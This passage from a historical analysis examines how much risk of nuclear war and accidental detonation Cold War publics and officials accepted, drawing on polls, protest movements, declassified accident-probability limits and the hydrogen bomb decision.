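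Kahn kept no systematic record of the answers, and the people he met were probably more interested in strategy than most. He also asked how many deaths would be acceptable if war came, rather than what chance of war would be acceptable. He had a professional interest in the answer, because he wanted larger forces and civil defence to make the American promise believable. In a 1960 article, he warned that within a few years the United States might be unwilling to accept a Soviet retaliatory blow "no matter what the provocation". Two years later, in *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, he was still asking how many million lives a president would risk by standing firm.

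Another of Kahn's informal questions comes closer to testing the 1% figure. According to Wohlstetter's (2010) summary in *Herman Kahn*, a collection of extracts, he asked people to choose between two nuclear forces. One was invulnerable but carried a 1% risk of accidental war, while the other was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack. Most people chose the second, preferring to depend on an enemy's restraint rather than run a 1% risk from their own side's weapons. Elsewhere in the book, Kahn wrote that most people would not live even with a *friendly* force "that may not be reliably controlled".

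Taken with the question about Europe, this suggests that people judged a nuclear risk by its purpose. Many of Kahn's acquaintances would accept appalling losses to keep a promise to allies, but most people he asked would not accept a small chance of dying by mistake. The Cold War carried both kinds of risk, so people who supported deterrence may never have agreed to the risk from faulty computers and misread radar screens.

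### Protest against fallout, arsenals and missiles

Nuclear testing gave people a reason to protest even if war never came. American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere spread radioactive fallout around the world, and scientists found it in milk and in children's teeth. A scare in 1959 brought fallout to the attention of many families. Groups such as the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, founded in 1957, and Women Strike for Peace campaigned for a test ban. In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament drew large crowds to its Easter marches.

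In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbade nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not forbid underground tests, and both superpowers continued them for decades. The treaty therefore ended most of the harm people were already suffering but left the danger of war largely unchanged. Graham calls the treaty a "partial success".

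Arms control also calmed the public. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* describes American involvement with the nuclear threat as cyclical, with a long passive stretch from 1963 to the late 1970s. He quotes the former diplomat George Kennan, who wrote in 1981 that Americans had piled up weapons "like lemmings headed for the sea". Boyer thinks this is unfair to the public's record as a whole but chillingly accurate for the passive years.

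The next wave of protest came when détente broke down. Protesters in the United States mainly demanded a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On 12 June 1982 up to a million people marched through New York to Central Park for disarmament. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in all but Arizona.

Polls found support far beyond the protest movement. Fiske reports that 77% of Americans favoured a mutual freeze, though not a unilateral one, with little difference by sex, age, income or education. Smith's *Red in the Morning* shows that support for major efforts to reach nuclear agreements with the Soviets rose from 58% in 1975 to 71% in 1984, even as relations between the two countries worsened.

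Fear of imminent war does not seem to have caused this. Powell found in a master's thesis on the period that vivid campaigns about nuclear catastrophe did not make the public think war more imminent. Fiske found similar results for *The Day After*, a television film of November 1983 about the aftermath of a nuclear attack. Viewers thought about nuclear war more for a few weeks and expected its aftermath to be worse, but they did not change their views on how likely war was or what the government should do. Most had already favoured a mutual freeze before seeing the film.

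Between 1981 and 1983, hundreds of thousands of people marched in Bonn, London, The Hague and other western European cities against the missiles that NATO had decided in 1979 to deploy. The first missiles still arrived in November 1983.

British and West German voters had already had a chance to stop the missiles. In March 1983 West Germans re-elected a government committed to deploying them. In the British election that June, the Labour Party promised to refuse the missiles and give up Britain's own nuclear weapons, and it suffered one of its worst defeats. In 1984 Walter Mondale, who supported a nuclear weapons freeze, lost 49 of the 50 American states to President Reagan. People vote on many issues, and the economy and the Falklands War probably mattered more to most Britons than the missiles did. But voters who wanted a less nuclear policy could choose one in these elections, and most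 gave priority to something else.

### Whether protest changed policy

The historian Lawrence Wittner makes the fullest case that protest worked, in his three-volume *The Struggle Against the Bomb* (1993–2003). He argues that governments would have built more weapons, and might well have used them, if popular resistance had not made this politically damaging. In his account of the test ban, he stresses the pressure of world opinion over fallout and the role of Norman Cousins, a founder of the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. He points out that Reagan came to office hostile to arms control but soon took up a proposal close to one of the demands of European protesters in the 1980s, that neither side should have medium-range missiles in Europe. He also traces some of the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's ideas to contacts with Western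 peace activists and scientists.

Graham's thesis offers some polling evidence for this view. He compared public opinion with government decisions on four arms control initiatives between 1945 and 1980, and concluded that the size of the majority was what mattered.

| Share of the public in favour | Effect on policy, according to Graham |
|---|---|
| Under 50% | Rarely influences decisions |
| 50–59% | Popular presidents can defy it, but opponents can exploit this |
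| 60–69% | Prevails even against powerful parts of the bureaucracy |
| 70–79% | Makes the political system act and deters opposition |
| 80% or more | Sweeps all opposition away |

By this scale the freeze should have succeeded. It had 77% support, yet the United States never froze its arsenal. The House of Representatives passed a weakened, non-binding resolution in May 1983, and the Senate rejected the idea that autumn. Graham says the outcome also depends on how well political activists understand public opinion and how skilfully they appeal to it. Reagan's side appealed to it skilfully by arguing for reducing weapons instead of freezing them, and by opening talks on long-range weapons within weeks of the New York rally, so that a voter could favour both arms control and Reagan. Even a very large majority can be easy to satisfy if its members know little about the details.

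Graham notes that many statesmen and scholars hold the rival view that public opinion had little or no effect. On this account, Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed to the test ban because the Cuban crisis had frightened them, both had recently completed large series of tests, and they hoped to slow the spread of the bomb. Some historians credit the treaties of the late 1980s to Reagan's military build-up, arguing that the Soviet Union could not afford to match it. Others credit Gorbachev, who wanted to spend less on weapons whatever Western protesters did.

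The timing of events weakens the strongest claims on both sides. The Western marches peaked in 1983, but Reagan and Gorbachev did not sign the treaty eliminating their medium-range land-based missiles until December 1987, after the protests had subsided and the Soviet leadership had changed, so protest alone evidently wasn't enough. Yet Reagan had proposed eliminating those missiles in 1981, when the protests were growing and his build-up had barely begun, and he softened his tone towards Moscow early in 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power. A moderate version of Wittner's case fits these events best. Protest made it politically damaging for Western leaders to seem uninterested in agreement, and it helped determine what they offered, but the offers came to nothing until a Soviet leader wanted to accept them.

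The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 in the mid-2020s, though most of the cuts came after the Cold War had ended. If governments made even some of these cuts because their citizens demanded them, people in 1983 had not accepted the level of risk they lived with. That level was partly the result of a struggle for arms cuts that they had, at most, partly won.

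### Countries that had no say

Many of the people at risk belonged to neither alliance. Weapons and Warfare, an anonymous military history blog, describes the American war plan of the early 1960s, under which a pre-emptive attack would have used 3,423 nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs reportedly estimated that fallout would kill 100 million people in neutral countries such as Finland, Austria and Afghanistan, as well as hundreds of millions in the communist countries. The blog is a weak source, but Daniel Ellsberg, who saw the estimates as a government consultant in 1961, gives about the same number.

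Kahn wrote, in a passage that Wohlstetter reprints, that perhaps two-thirds of the world's inhabitants "do not feel it is their quarrel but feel it is their world". He concluded that the United States should avoid looking too dangerous to neutrals, but he did not suggest consulting them.

Neutral governments could only bargain with the nuclear powers. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised in return to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Many governments came to believe that the nuclear powers had not kept this promise. In July 2017, 122 states voted at the United Nations to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans making, possessing, using or threatening to use them. The treaty came into force in January 2021, and more than 70 states had joined by the end of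 2025.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty, and neither has any member of NATO. The treaty binds only its members, so it has not removed any weapons. Some members gave up very little by signing, because they had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed protector. The treaty is useful here as a record of dissent, because its members have formally refused to approve a danger they cannot escape. By contrast, Japan and most of NATO's non-nuclear members rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, so their governments, at least, have accepted some risk for a benefit.

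### Resignation and acceptance

Many citizens of the nuclear powers expected a war, feared it and wanted a freeze, yet did little about it. Their inaction is hard to interpret, but research on the minority who did act offers the best clue. Fiske found that antinuclear activists held only somewhat stronger views than everyone else, but they thought about nuclear war more often and believed that people like themselves could help to prevent it. Activists and non-activists mostly agreed about the danger and the remedy, which suggests that non-activists did little because they doubted they could make a difference, not because they were content.

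That favours resignation over acceptance, but Fiske notes that most people take almost no part in politics beyond voting, whatever the issue. They would probably have been just as inactive about a policy they mildly liked. Inaction is therefore weak evidence of either resignation or acceptance, and inferring consent from it would mean inferring consent to nearly everything governments do.

Willing acceptance of the risk explains some of the record better than resignation does. Most Americans approved of the blockade of Cuba, rejected a unilateral freeze and voted for presidents who kept the arsenal. They seem to have wanted deterrence while there was an armed adversary, but less of it as soon as both sides could agree to cut back. On that reading, the public accepted the risk conditionally, opposing disarmament by one side alone but still wanting the danger reduced.

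Recent surveys find a similar mixture. In a YouGov poll, 46% of Americans thought the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years, including 57% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans. A majority believed nuclear weapons were making the world less safe, but opinion was divided on whether the country should dismantle its own. Smeltz, Kafura and Weiner report in *Majority in US Want to Learn More about Nuclear Policy* that Americans credit the arsenal with deterring attacks but are less sure how it affects their personal safety.

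Americans have had few occasions to act on their views about nuclear weapons. When the Trump administration and Congress were deciding the future of several weapons programmes and arms control treaties, *Americans on Nuclear Weapons* (Kull, Gallagher and colleagues, 2019) observed that there had been little public debate and that the public had played "virtually no role in the process".

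## Numerical limits officials set for nuclear accidents

In the 1950s, military analysts began working out in secret what chance of a nuclear disaster the American public would accept, though nobody asked the public. They set limits only for the accidental explosion of an American weapon.

### The 1955 and 1957 limits

In June 1955 the US Army's Office of Special Weapons Development produced a study called "Acceptable Military Risks from Accidental Detonation of Atomic Weapons". Hellman reports in a post for the Federation of American Scientists that no copy seems to be available. Its conclusions survive in a later secret report, *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957). The cover of this report names Field Command of the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, a military agency at Sandia Base in Albuquerque, though some writers credit it to Sandia, the weapons laboratory.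 According to a notice inside, Field Command published the report to exchange ideas and had not approved its conclusions.

The Army analysts worked out what size of nuclear explosion would have caused as much death and property damage as each major American catastrophe of the previous 50 years, then plotted how often disasters of each size occurred. Since the nation had survived these disasters, they inferred that it could survive nuclear accidents at a similar rate. They proposed roughly that rate as the limit for wartime and about a tenth of it for peacetime. Later accounts usually mistakenly describe the peacetime limits as equal to the disaster rate.

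The table gives the peacetime limits by yield, or explosive power, measured in kilotons (thousands of tons) or megatons (millions of tons) of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons.

| Yield of the weapon | Limit per year, whole country | Chance of an accident in ten years at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 1–10 megatons | 1 in 20,000 | 0.05% |
| 100–1,000 kilotons | 1 in 3,300 | 0.3% |
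| 10–100 kilotons | 1 in 500 | 2% |
| 1–10 kilotons | 1 in 125 | 8% |
| 0.1–1 kiloton | 1 in 20 | 39% |

Together, these limits would have permitted an accidental nuclear explosion about every 17 years, usually of less than a kiloton. The limits for the largest weapons imply a natural disaster of equal destructiveness about once in 10,000 years, a frequency that can't be measured from 50 years of data. To set those limits, the analysts must have extended their curve far beyond the disasters they had studied.

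The 1957 report called the Army's figures "debatable". It argued that people see earthquakes, floods and tornadoes as tragic but unavoidable, but would probably blame a nuclear weapon accident on the "irresponsible" military and scientists. It warned that angry voters might then force the military to cut back its weapons programmes. The report did not consider whether those voters should have a say in the limit.

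To set a goal for weapon designers, the author divided the national rates among the weapons in a hypothetical stockpile for the early 1960s. Each weapon was to have less than a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding by accident during its time in the stockpile, from any cause, including human error and sabotage. If that goal made a weapon "militarily unusable", the author would allow looser limits. For weapons ready for use, such as bombs loaded on aircraft, these were 1 in 50,000 for yields above 10 kilotons and 1 in 10,000 for smaller ones. The author wrote that if the country wanted to be able to retaliate, "it must accept some degree of risk". By the report's calculation, the looser limits left a 22% chance that at least one ready weapon of 1 to 10 kilotons would explode by accident within ten years.

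The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project report also describes two ways an accident could lead to war. An enemy might use the confusion to attack, or Americans might mistake the explosion for an attack and retaliate. But officials assumed that only one weapon would explode when they set the limits, so the limits don't account for war, which might have been the worst consequence of an accident.

### Extending the limit to war

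In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, Hellman calculates how much risk of nuclear war the same reasoning would allow. He assumes that the Army meant to permit as many deaths a year, on average, from nuclear accidents as from natural disasters such as floods, storms and earthquakes, which kill about 500 Americans a year. If a full-scale nuclear war would kill 100 million Americans, its annual probability could be no more than 1 in 200,000. For a terrorist bomb that killed 100,000 people, the annual limit would be 1 in 200.

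A 1% annual risk of full-scale war is 2,000 times Hellman's limit. Even Bundy's low estimate of the risk during the Cuban missile crisis, averaged over the years of the Cold War, is as much as 50 times the limit.

Hellman does not endorse the method, and he suspects that the 1957 report was sloppy. He and a colleague thought ten years was far too short a period for judging whether the country was safe from accidents. He also calculated that a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the largest weapons, combined with 500 deaths a year, implies that a single accident would kill 50 million people, about a third of the population at the time. He calls this figure ridiculously high, but his calculation leaves out the Army's factor of ten. If the peacetime limits allowed only a tenth of the deaths from natural disasters, the implied toll falls to 5 million, which is less absurd for a weapon of more than 10 megatons.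 The same correction tightens his limit for nuclear war to 1 in 2 million a year.

A more serious objection is to using natural disasters as a standard at all. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, argues that unavoidable natural dangers don't justify inflicting avoidable ones on other people. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that many more die of natural causes. Kent instead uses British rules for radioactive waste, which aim to keep the risk of killing about five people below 1 in a million a year. On that basis, the limit for a war that killed 100 million people would be 1 in 20 trillion a year, which is 100 million times stricter than Hellman's.

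Defenders of deterrence could object that an accidental explosion benefits nobody, whereas the weapons may have prevented a major conventional war. If they prevented one like the Second World War, which killed about 400,000 Americans, every 25 years, they saved an average of 16,000 American lives a year. That would offset a 1-in-6,000 annual risk of a nuclear war that killed 100 million. This risk is much higher than Hellman's limit but about 60 times lower than 1%. The calculation leaves out the dead of other countries and whatever value Americans placed on not living under Soviet domination, so it can't show that deterrence wasn't worth the risk. But anyone defending a 1% risk has to rely heavily on benefits other than American lives saved.

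### The 1968 design criteria

A change in weapon design made accidents more worrying in the late 1950s. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* explains that crews had kept the nuclear material of early bombs separate until shortly before use, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. Newer weapons contained the material permanently and relied on switches to keep electrical power from the detonators. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two such bombs. The break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and a single low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion. Crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in January 1968 scattered radioactive material.

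Different agencies had been using incompatible safety figures. Only some assumed that an accident had already happened, and it was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or to all of them. In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee through which the military dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, set a common standard. His letter, quoted in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang 2012), limited the chance of a premature nuclear explosion in normal storage and handling to 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In a fire, crash or other abnormal event, the limit was 1 in a million per accident.

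The United States then had about 30,000 nuclear weapons. If each had a lifetime of 30 years, the first limit would allow a risk of about 1 in a million a year for the whole stockpile. Wolfgang counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, almost all between 1950 and 1980, or about one a year, so the second limit would add about as much. Walske's standard therefore amounts to a national limit of about 1 in 500,000 a year for the explosion of a single weapon. Two years later the Joint Chiefs of Staff put the average annual chance of nuclear war at 1%, which is 5,000 times higher.

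The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Walske's limits covered only malfunctions in the weapon's own components before it received the first arming signal. They did not cover the risk that an officer would misread a warning or that a president would order an attack. NTI's *A Perfect Record* raises the similar concern that the criteria for certifying American weapons may not account enough for human error.

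Nobody could check directly whether a weapon met the standard, either. Wolfgang says proving a failure rate of 1 in a million would take tens or hundreds of thousands of test parts, more than the weapons themselves would ever need. Engineers instead combined safety devices that fail independently. Two devices that each have a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 have a combined rate of 1 in a million. When Sandia's engineers tested existing components in fires, they found that circuit boards melted and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. They devised a much safer design within about two years, but by 1990 only half the stockpile had it.

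Weaver attributes the delay to cost and to a fear that extra safety devices might stop a weapon from working in war. A later Department of Defense manual requires safety improvements only as far as cost and operational feasibility allow. Walske's criteria guided the design of new weapons and the refurbishment of old ones, but the military kept many weapons in service without the safer design.

### Compton's reported threshold

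The only limit said to have been set for a nuclear catastrophe much larger than an accident dates from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton.

The novelist Pearl Buck described their conversation in a 1959 magazine article based on an interview with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage, according to which Compton would not have gone ahead if calculation had shown a chance of more than about three in a million that the explosion would vaporise the earth. The calculated chance was "slightly less", so he went ahead. Compton also told Buck that it would be better to "accept the slavery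 of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

The calculation in this story almost certainly never happened. Kent points out that the scientists' main report on the subject contains no estimate of the risk and nothing from which to derive one. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, denied the danger in a 1946 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He later wrote that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Horgan reports in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Bethe thought Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, wonders how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations closely match Compton's 1956 memoir.

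But Compton may still have named the threshold. Kent notes that Compton apparently never corrected the article, although it portrayed him as gambling with humanity's survival. Bethe told Horgan in 1991 that Compton had not seen the calculations and was still worried when he gave the interview. Physicists also had some room for doubt before the first test in July 1945 because, according to Physics Today, they had no experimental data on how readily the relevant nuclei fuse.

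The story is therefore reasonable evidence of what Compton thought in 1959, but poor evidence that anyone applied a numerical limit during the war. If he held this view during the war, he would have given up the bomb over a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world, even while fearing that Germany might build one first. With a world population of about 2.3 billion, that chance amounts to an average of about 7,000 deaths. His limit applied to a single test and to human extinction, so it is weak evidence of what yearly risk of nuclear war he would have accepted.

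### Why accidents had limits and war had none

Part of the explanation is that a weapon designer needs a number to work to and can act on it by adding a switch or a barrier. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety*, a secret 1961 report, divides the hazards into spontaneous equipment failures, failures caused by fire or shock, human mistakes and deliberate unauthorised acts. Engineers could calculate the risk of spontaneous failures fairly well, but they understood human behaviour least. The 1957 report's estimate that human error was ten times as likely as component failure to set off a weapon was only an "educated guess". The outbreak of war depends almost entirely on human decisions, including those of an adversary, and no American agency was responsible for estimating its probability.

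Officials also saw the risk of an accident differently from the risk of war. The 1957 report calls the possibility of an accidental explosion unacceptable "unless necessary to provide for an adequate national defense". An accident would bring no benefit, and the public would blame the military for it. The risk of war came from the policy that was supposed to prevent war, so officials could regard it as necessary for safety or as the enemy's fault. A strict limit on the risk of war would also have been awkward. If in 1970 the Joint Chiefs had adopted a limit like Hellman's, the risk by their own estimate would have been a couple of thousand times higher than the limit.

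When safety and readiness conflicted, readiness usually came first. The 1957 report's limit for large weapons ready for use was 200 times looser than its design goal, and the military kept less safe weapons in service for decades after Walske's letter. Governments' conduct is therefore a better guide than their safety standards to how much risk they will tolerate, and predictions of how much AI risk they will accept should give it more weight.

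The written limits for accidents are better evidence of what officials thought they should allow than the risk of war is. Analysts chose these limits in advance, for dangers they believed they could control, and set those for the most destructive accidents far below 1% a year. Officials never set a limit on the risk of war, so the accident limits are also a better precedent for a regulatory limit.

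Neither kind of evidence shows what the public would have agreed to. The 1957 report was secret, and readers learned of it mainly from Eric Schlosser's 2013 book *Command and Control*. Weaver recalls that after accidents in the intervening years, the military told the public that the chances of a nuclear explosion were "so remote that they can be ruled out completely".

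## Decisions to build or refuse the bomb

Officials tolerated a much larger risk of war than of accidents partly because they believed their adversaries left them no choice. Decisions in which somebody argued for refusing a weapon are the best test of that belief. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb is especially useful because the losing side wrote down its reasons.

### The hydrogen bomb debate

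President Truman announced on 23 September 1949 that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Within two weeks Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged his fellow commissioners to begin an intensive effort on the "Super", or hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to start a thermonuclear reaction, in which light atoms fuse, and adding more fuel can make it as powerful as its designers want. The commission expected the Super to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, although nobody yet knew how to make one.

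The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, about the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported on 30 October that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. None of the eight members present supported it. The same report called for more atomic weapons suited to the battlefield, so the members did not oppose nuclear weapons in general.

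Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. They argued that its danger to humanity wholly outweighed any military advantage, because using it would mean slaughtering a vast number of civilians. They worried that even a few explosions might spread radioactivity around the world, and they expected an American hydrogen bomb to turn world opinion against the United States. They did not assume that the Soviets would also renounce the weapon, but wrote that if the Soviets used it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

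The other two members, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed that the United States invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to develop hydrogen bombs. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

The five commissioners were divided, but in their memorandum to Truman, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), they agreed that the Soviets could probably build the weapon about as fast as the Americans could. They also agreed that the United States could detect the first Soviet test, that hydrogen bombs might not greatly increase the damage America could inflict by 1956, and that two rival programmes would intensify the arms race. Three, including the chairman, David Lilienthal, advised against going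 ahead. Another of the three, Henry Smyth, pointed out that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than one to proceed at full speed. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviets secretly about arms control, and to build the bomb if that failed or looked unpromising.

Two weeks later Strauss dropped the secret approach. His *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) argued that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds and might already be well on the way to having it. He doubted that the Kremlin would believe an American promise of restraint, and he warned that if the United States later went back on that promise, the Soviets might take it as a sign of hostile intent. He also addressed the fear of worldwide contamination, citing new studies that suggested it would take many hundreds of these bombs. The commission had earlier suggested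 perhaps ten.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the defense secretary that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. They also wanted it as an offensive weapon of "the greatest known power possibilities", which was a reason to build it even if the Soviets had no programme.

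The physicist Edward Teller had championed the hydrogen bomb since the war. Gorelik (2020), in *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, traces Teller's distrust of Moscow partly to the 1938 arrest of his friend, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau. Teller also thought any strong group of physicists who looked hard enough would find a workable design, so the Soviets might find one first. Hans Bethe disagreed. In 1952 he called Teller's crucial discovery largely accidental and warned that publicly intensifying the American effort would "force the Russians even more into developing this weapon".

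### Truman's decision

Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former adviser, reconstructed what followed in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books. By 19 January 1950 Truman had decided that the Joint Chiefs' position "made good sense". On 31 January the three men recommended going ahead, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. Truman reportedly asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They nodded, and he replied, "we have no choice". The story comes from Acheson's assistant, who probably heard it from Acheson soon afterwards.

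If Truman did ask this, he asked only whether the Soviets could build the bomb. He could also have asked whether an American bomb would stop them from building theirs, or how much the United States would lose by waiting. The General Advisory Committee had considered both questions, and its answers favoured restraint.

Truman faced pressure from Congress as well as from the Soviet Union. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, wanted a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb and hinted that Congress might react badly if Truman refused. Truman also wanted to decide before a public debate could begin. A senator had mentioned the bomb on television on 1 November, but the press took little notice until mid-January. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman told the country only that the Atomic Energy Commission would "continue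 its work" on all kinds of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

Secrecy also limited what officials knew. George Kennan, who headed the State Department's policy planning staff, never learned how many atomic bombs his country had, although the case for restraint depended on that stockpile. The General Advisory Committee, the commissioners and Strauss all gave rough odds that the hydrogen bomb would work, but neither they nor the Joint Chiefs estimated how much it would change the chance of war.

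### Whether restraint would have been matched

Bundy thought Truman made the right decision on the evidence before him, but criticised the failure to offer him any choice besides a crash programme and unilateral restraint. The United States could have proposed a ban on testing thermonuclear weapons. No country could be sure it had a hydrogen bomb without testing one, and debris from a large test could be detected outside the country, as the Americans had detected the Soviet atomic test. A ban would therefore have required no inspectors on Soviet territory. Scientists on both sides could have continued theoretical work, so neither government would have had to trust the other to stop it.

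The core of this idea came from Fermi and Rabi, but there is no record that anyone asked them to develop it. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the Second World War, urged Acheson in 1952 to seek a ban before the first American test. A State Department panel that included Bush and Oppenheimer also tried to get the test postponed. Paul Nitze, then the department's head of policy planning, objected that the Soviets would use a ban to catch up and then break it, and that detection from outside might not always work. The test went ahead on 1 November 1952. Bundy was defending an idea he had worked on as the panel's secretary, but even he did not claim that Stalin would have accepted a ban.

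Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident and won the Nobel Peace Prize, was sure that Stalin would have built the bomb even if the United States had held back. In a 1989 passage that Gorelik translates, Sakharov wrote that Stalin and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the nuclear programme, already understood the weapon's potential. They would have seen any American restraint as a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and would have taken advantage of it. According to an abstract of *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), he also dismissed the idea of an agreement.

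Sakharov worked on the programme, and the dates support him. Gorelik reports that Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1946 and that the government expanded the work in June 1948, well before Truman's decision. But Sakharov was a young physicist at the time, not one of Stalin's advisers, and the United States never made an offer that would have tested the Soviet response.

American decisions seem to have sped up the Soviet programme. Goncharov's history *The Race Accelerates*, based largely on closed Russian archives, shows that the committee in charge of the programme discussed the hydrogen bomb no more than four days after Truman's directive. On 26 February 1950 the Soviet government ordered work on two designs and set a date for the first test. After the American test of 1952, Beria told his scientists to "marshal every effort". Another American test in March 1954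 convinced them that an efficient design existed, and they discovered it within about two months.

Timing alone doesn't prove that Truman's decision caused the Soviet decree. An earlier *Research note* in the journal International Security observes that Soviet writers did not cite the decision as a stimulus. But Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, concludes from Goncharov's evidence that the decision and both American tests made the Soviet effort more urgent. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that American tests also gave rivals essential information. That is doubtful for the 1952 test, because Goncharov's evidence indicates that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from it.

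American restraint would thus probably have slowed the Soviet programme without stopping it. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, considered whether such restraint would have endangered the United States. He imagined that the United States had held back in 1950 and the Soviets had not.

| | First full Soviet hydrogen bomb test | First full American test |
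|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1955 | November 1952 |
| York's worst plausible case | November 1955 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| York's most probable case | 1957 or 1958 | Well before the Soviet test |

In both of York's imagined cases, the Soviets test a smaller, partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, as they really did, and the Americans respond with a crash programme. Even in the worst case, the two countries finish within months of each other. York thought this gap would not have mattered, because building a large number of weapons after a test takes years. The United States also had a far larger stockpile of atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton design.

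York may have overestimated how long the Soviets would have taken without American tests. Goncharov dates their search for the right kind of design to 1952, before the first American test. But the American test of March 1954 contributed to their later success, so without it they would probably have been delayed. The worst case, which matters most for American security, doesn't depend on any delay.

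York also had the benefit of hindsight. In 1949 Strauss could reasonably fear that the Soviets were already close to success, and Holloway writes that the United States had no information about their thermonuclear programme before August 1953. Bundy accepted York's technical argument but thought that any president who had held back alone would have suffered the heaviest political damage once the Soviets succeeded.

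### The atomic bomb after the German threat had faded

The Manhattan Project is a simpler test, because the rival that had justified it stopped being a competitor before the bomb was built. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. The German army had concluded in 1942 that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and German physicists did only modest research after that. In November 1944 Allied investigators captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a weapon, but the project did not slow down. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first bomb test.

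Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos from Britain, joined the Manhattan Project because he believed that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using an atomic bomb. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb program, he asked to leave, and he left the laboratory on Christmas Eve. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to quit the project on grounds of conscience.

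Rotblat explained his decision to leave in a 1985 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He recalled General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Groves had died by the time the essay appeared, so Rotblat's memory is the source for the remark. Rotblat wrote that the most common reason his colleagues stayed was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped to save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers.

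Oppenheimer gave a similar account of the scientists' motives at his security hearing in 1954. He said that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue afterwards about what to do with it. He added that his committee would hardly have written its 1949 report in the same tone if it had known about the design Teller found in 1951. His opposition to the hydrogen bomb had evidently depended partly on doubts that it would work.

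American leaders had a serious reason to continue after Germany fell, because they were still at war with Japan. But Japan had no bomb programme close to producing a weapon, so the war with Japan gave them no reason to fear being second. The German threat helps explain why the United States started the project, but not why it finished. If Compton really did set a limit on the chance of destroying the world, that danger seems to be the only one that made a leader of the project think of stopping. Rotblat's departure shows that one scientist could refuse to take part, but his refusal did nothing to reduce the risk to everyone else.

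### Sweden and South Africa

Sweden had strong reasons to want the bomb. It was neutral and lay across the Baltic from the Soviet Union. It also had uranium, good engineers and a reactor programme. Military research began soon after Hiroshima, and in 1954 the supreme commander of the armed forces publicly called for nuclear weapons. The officers who supported this mainly wanted small weapons to use against an invading force.

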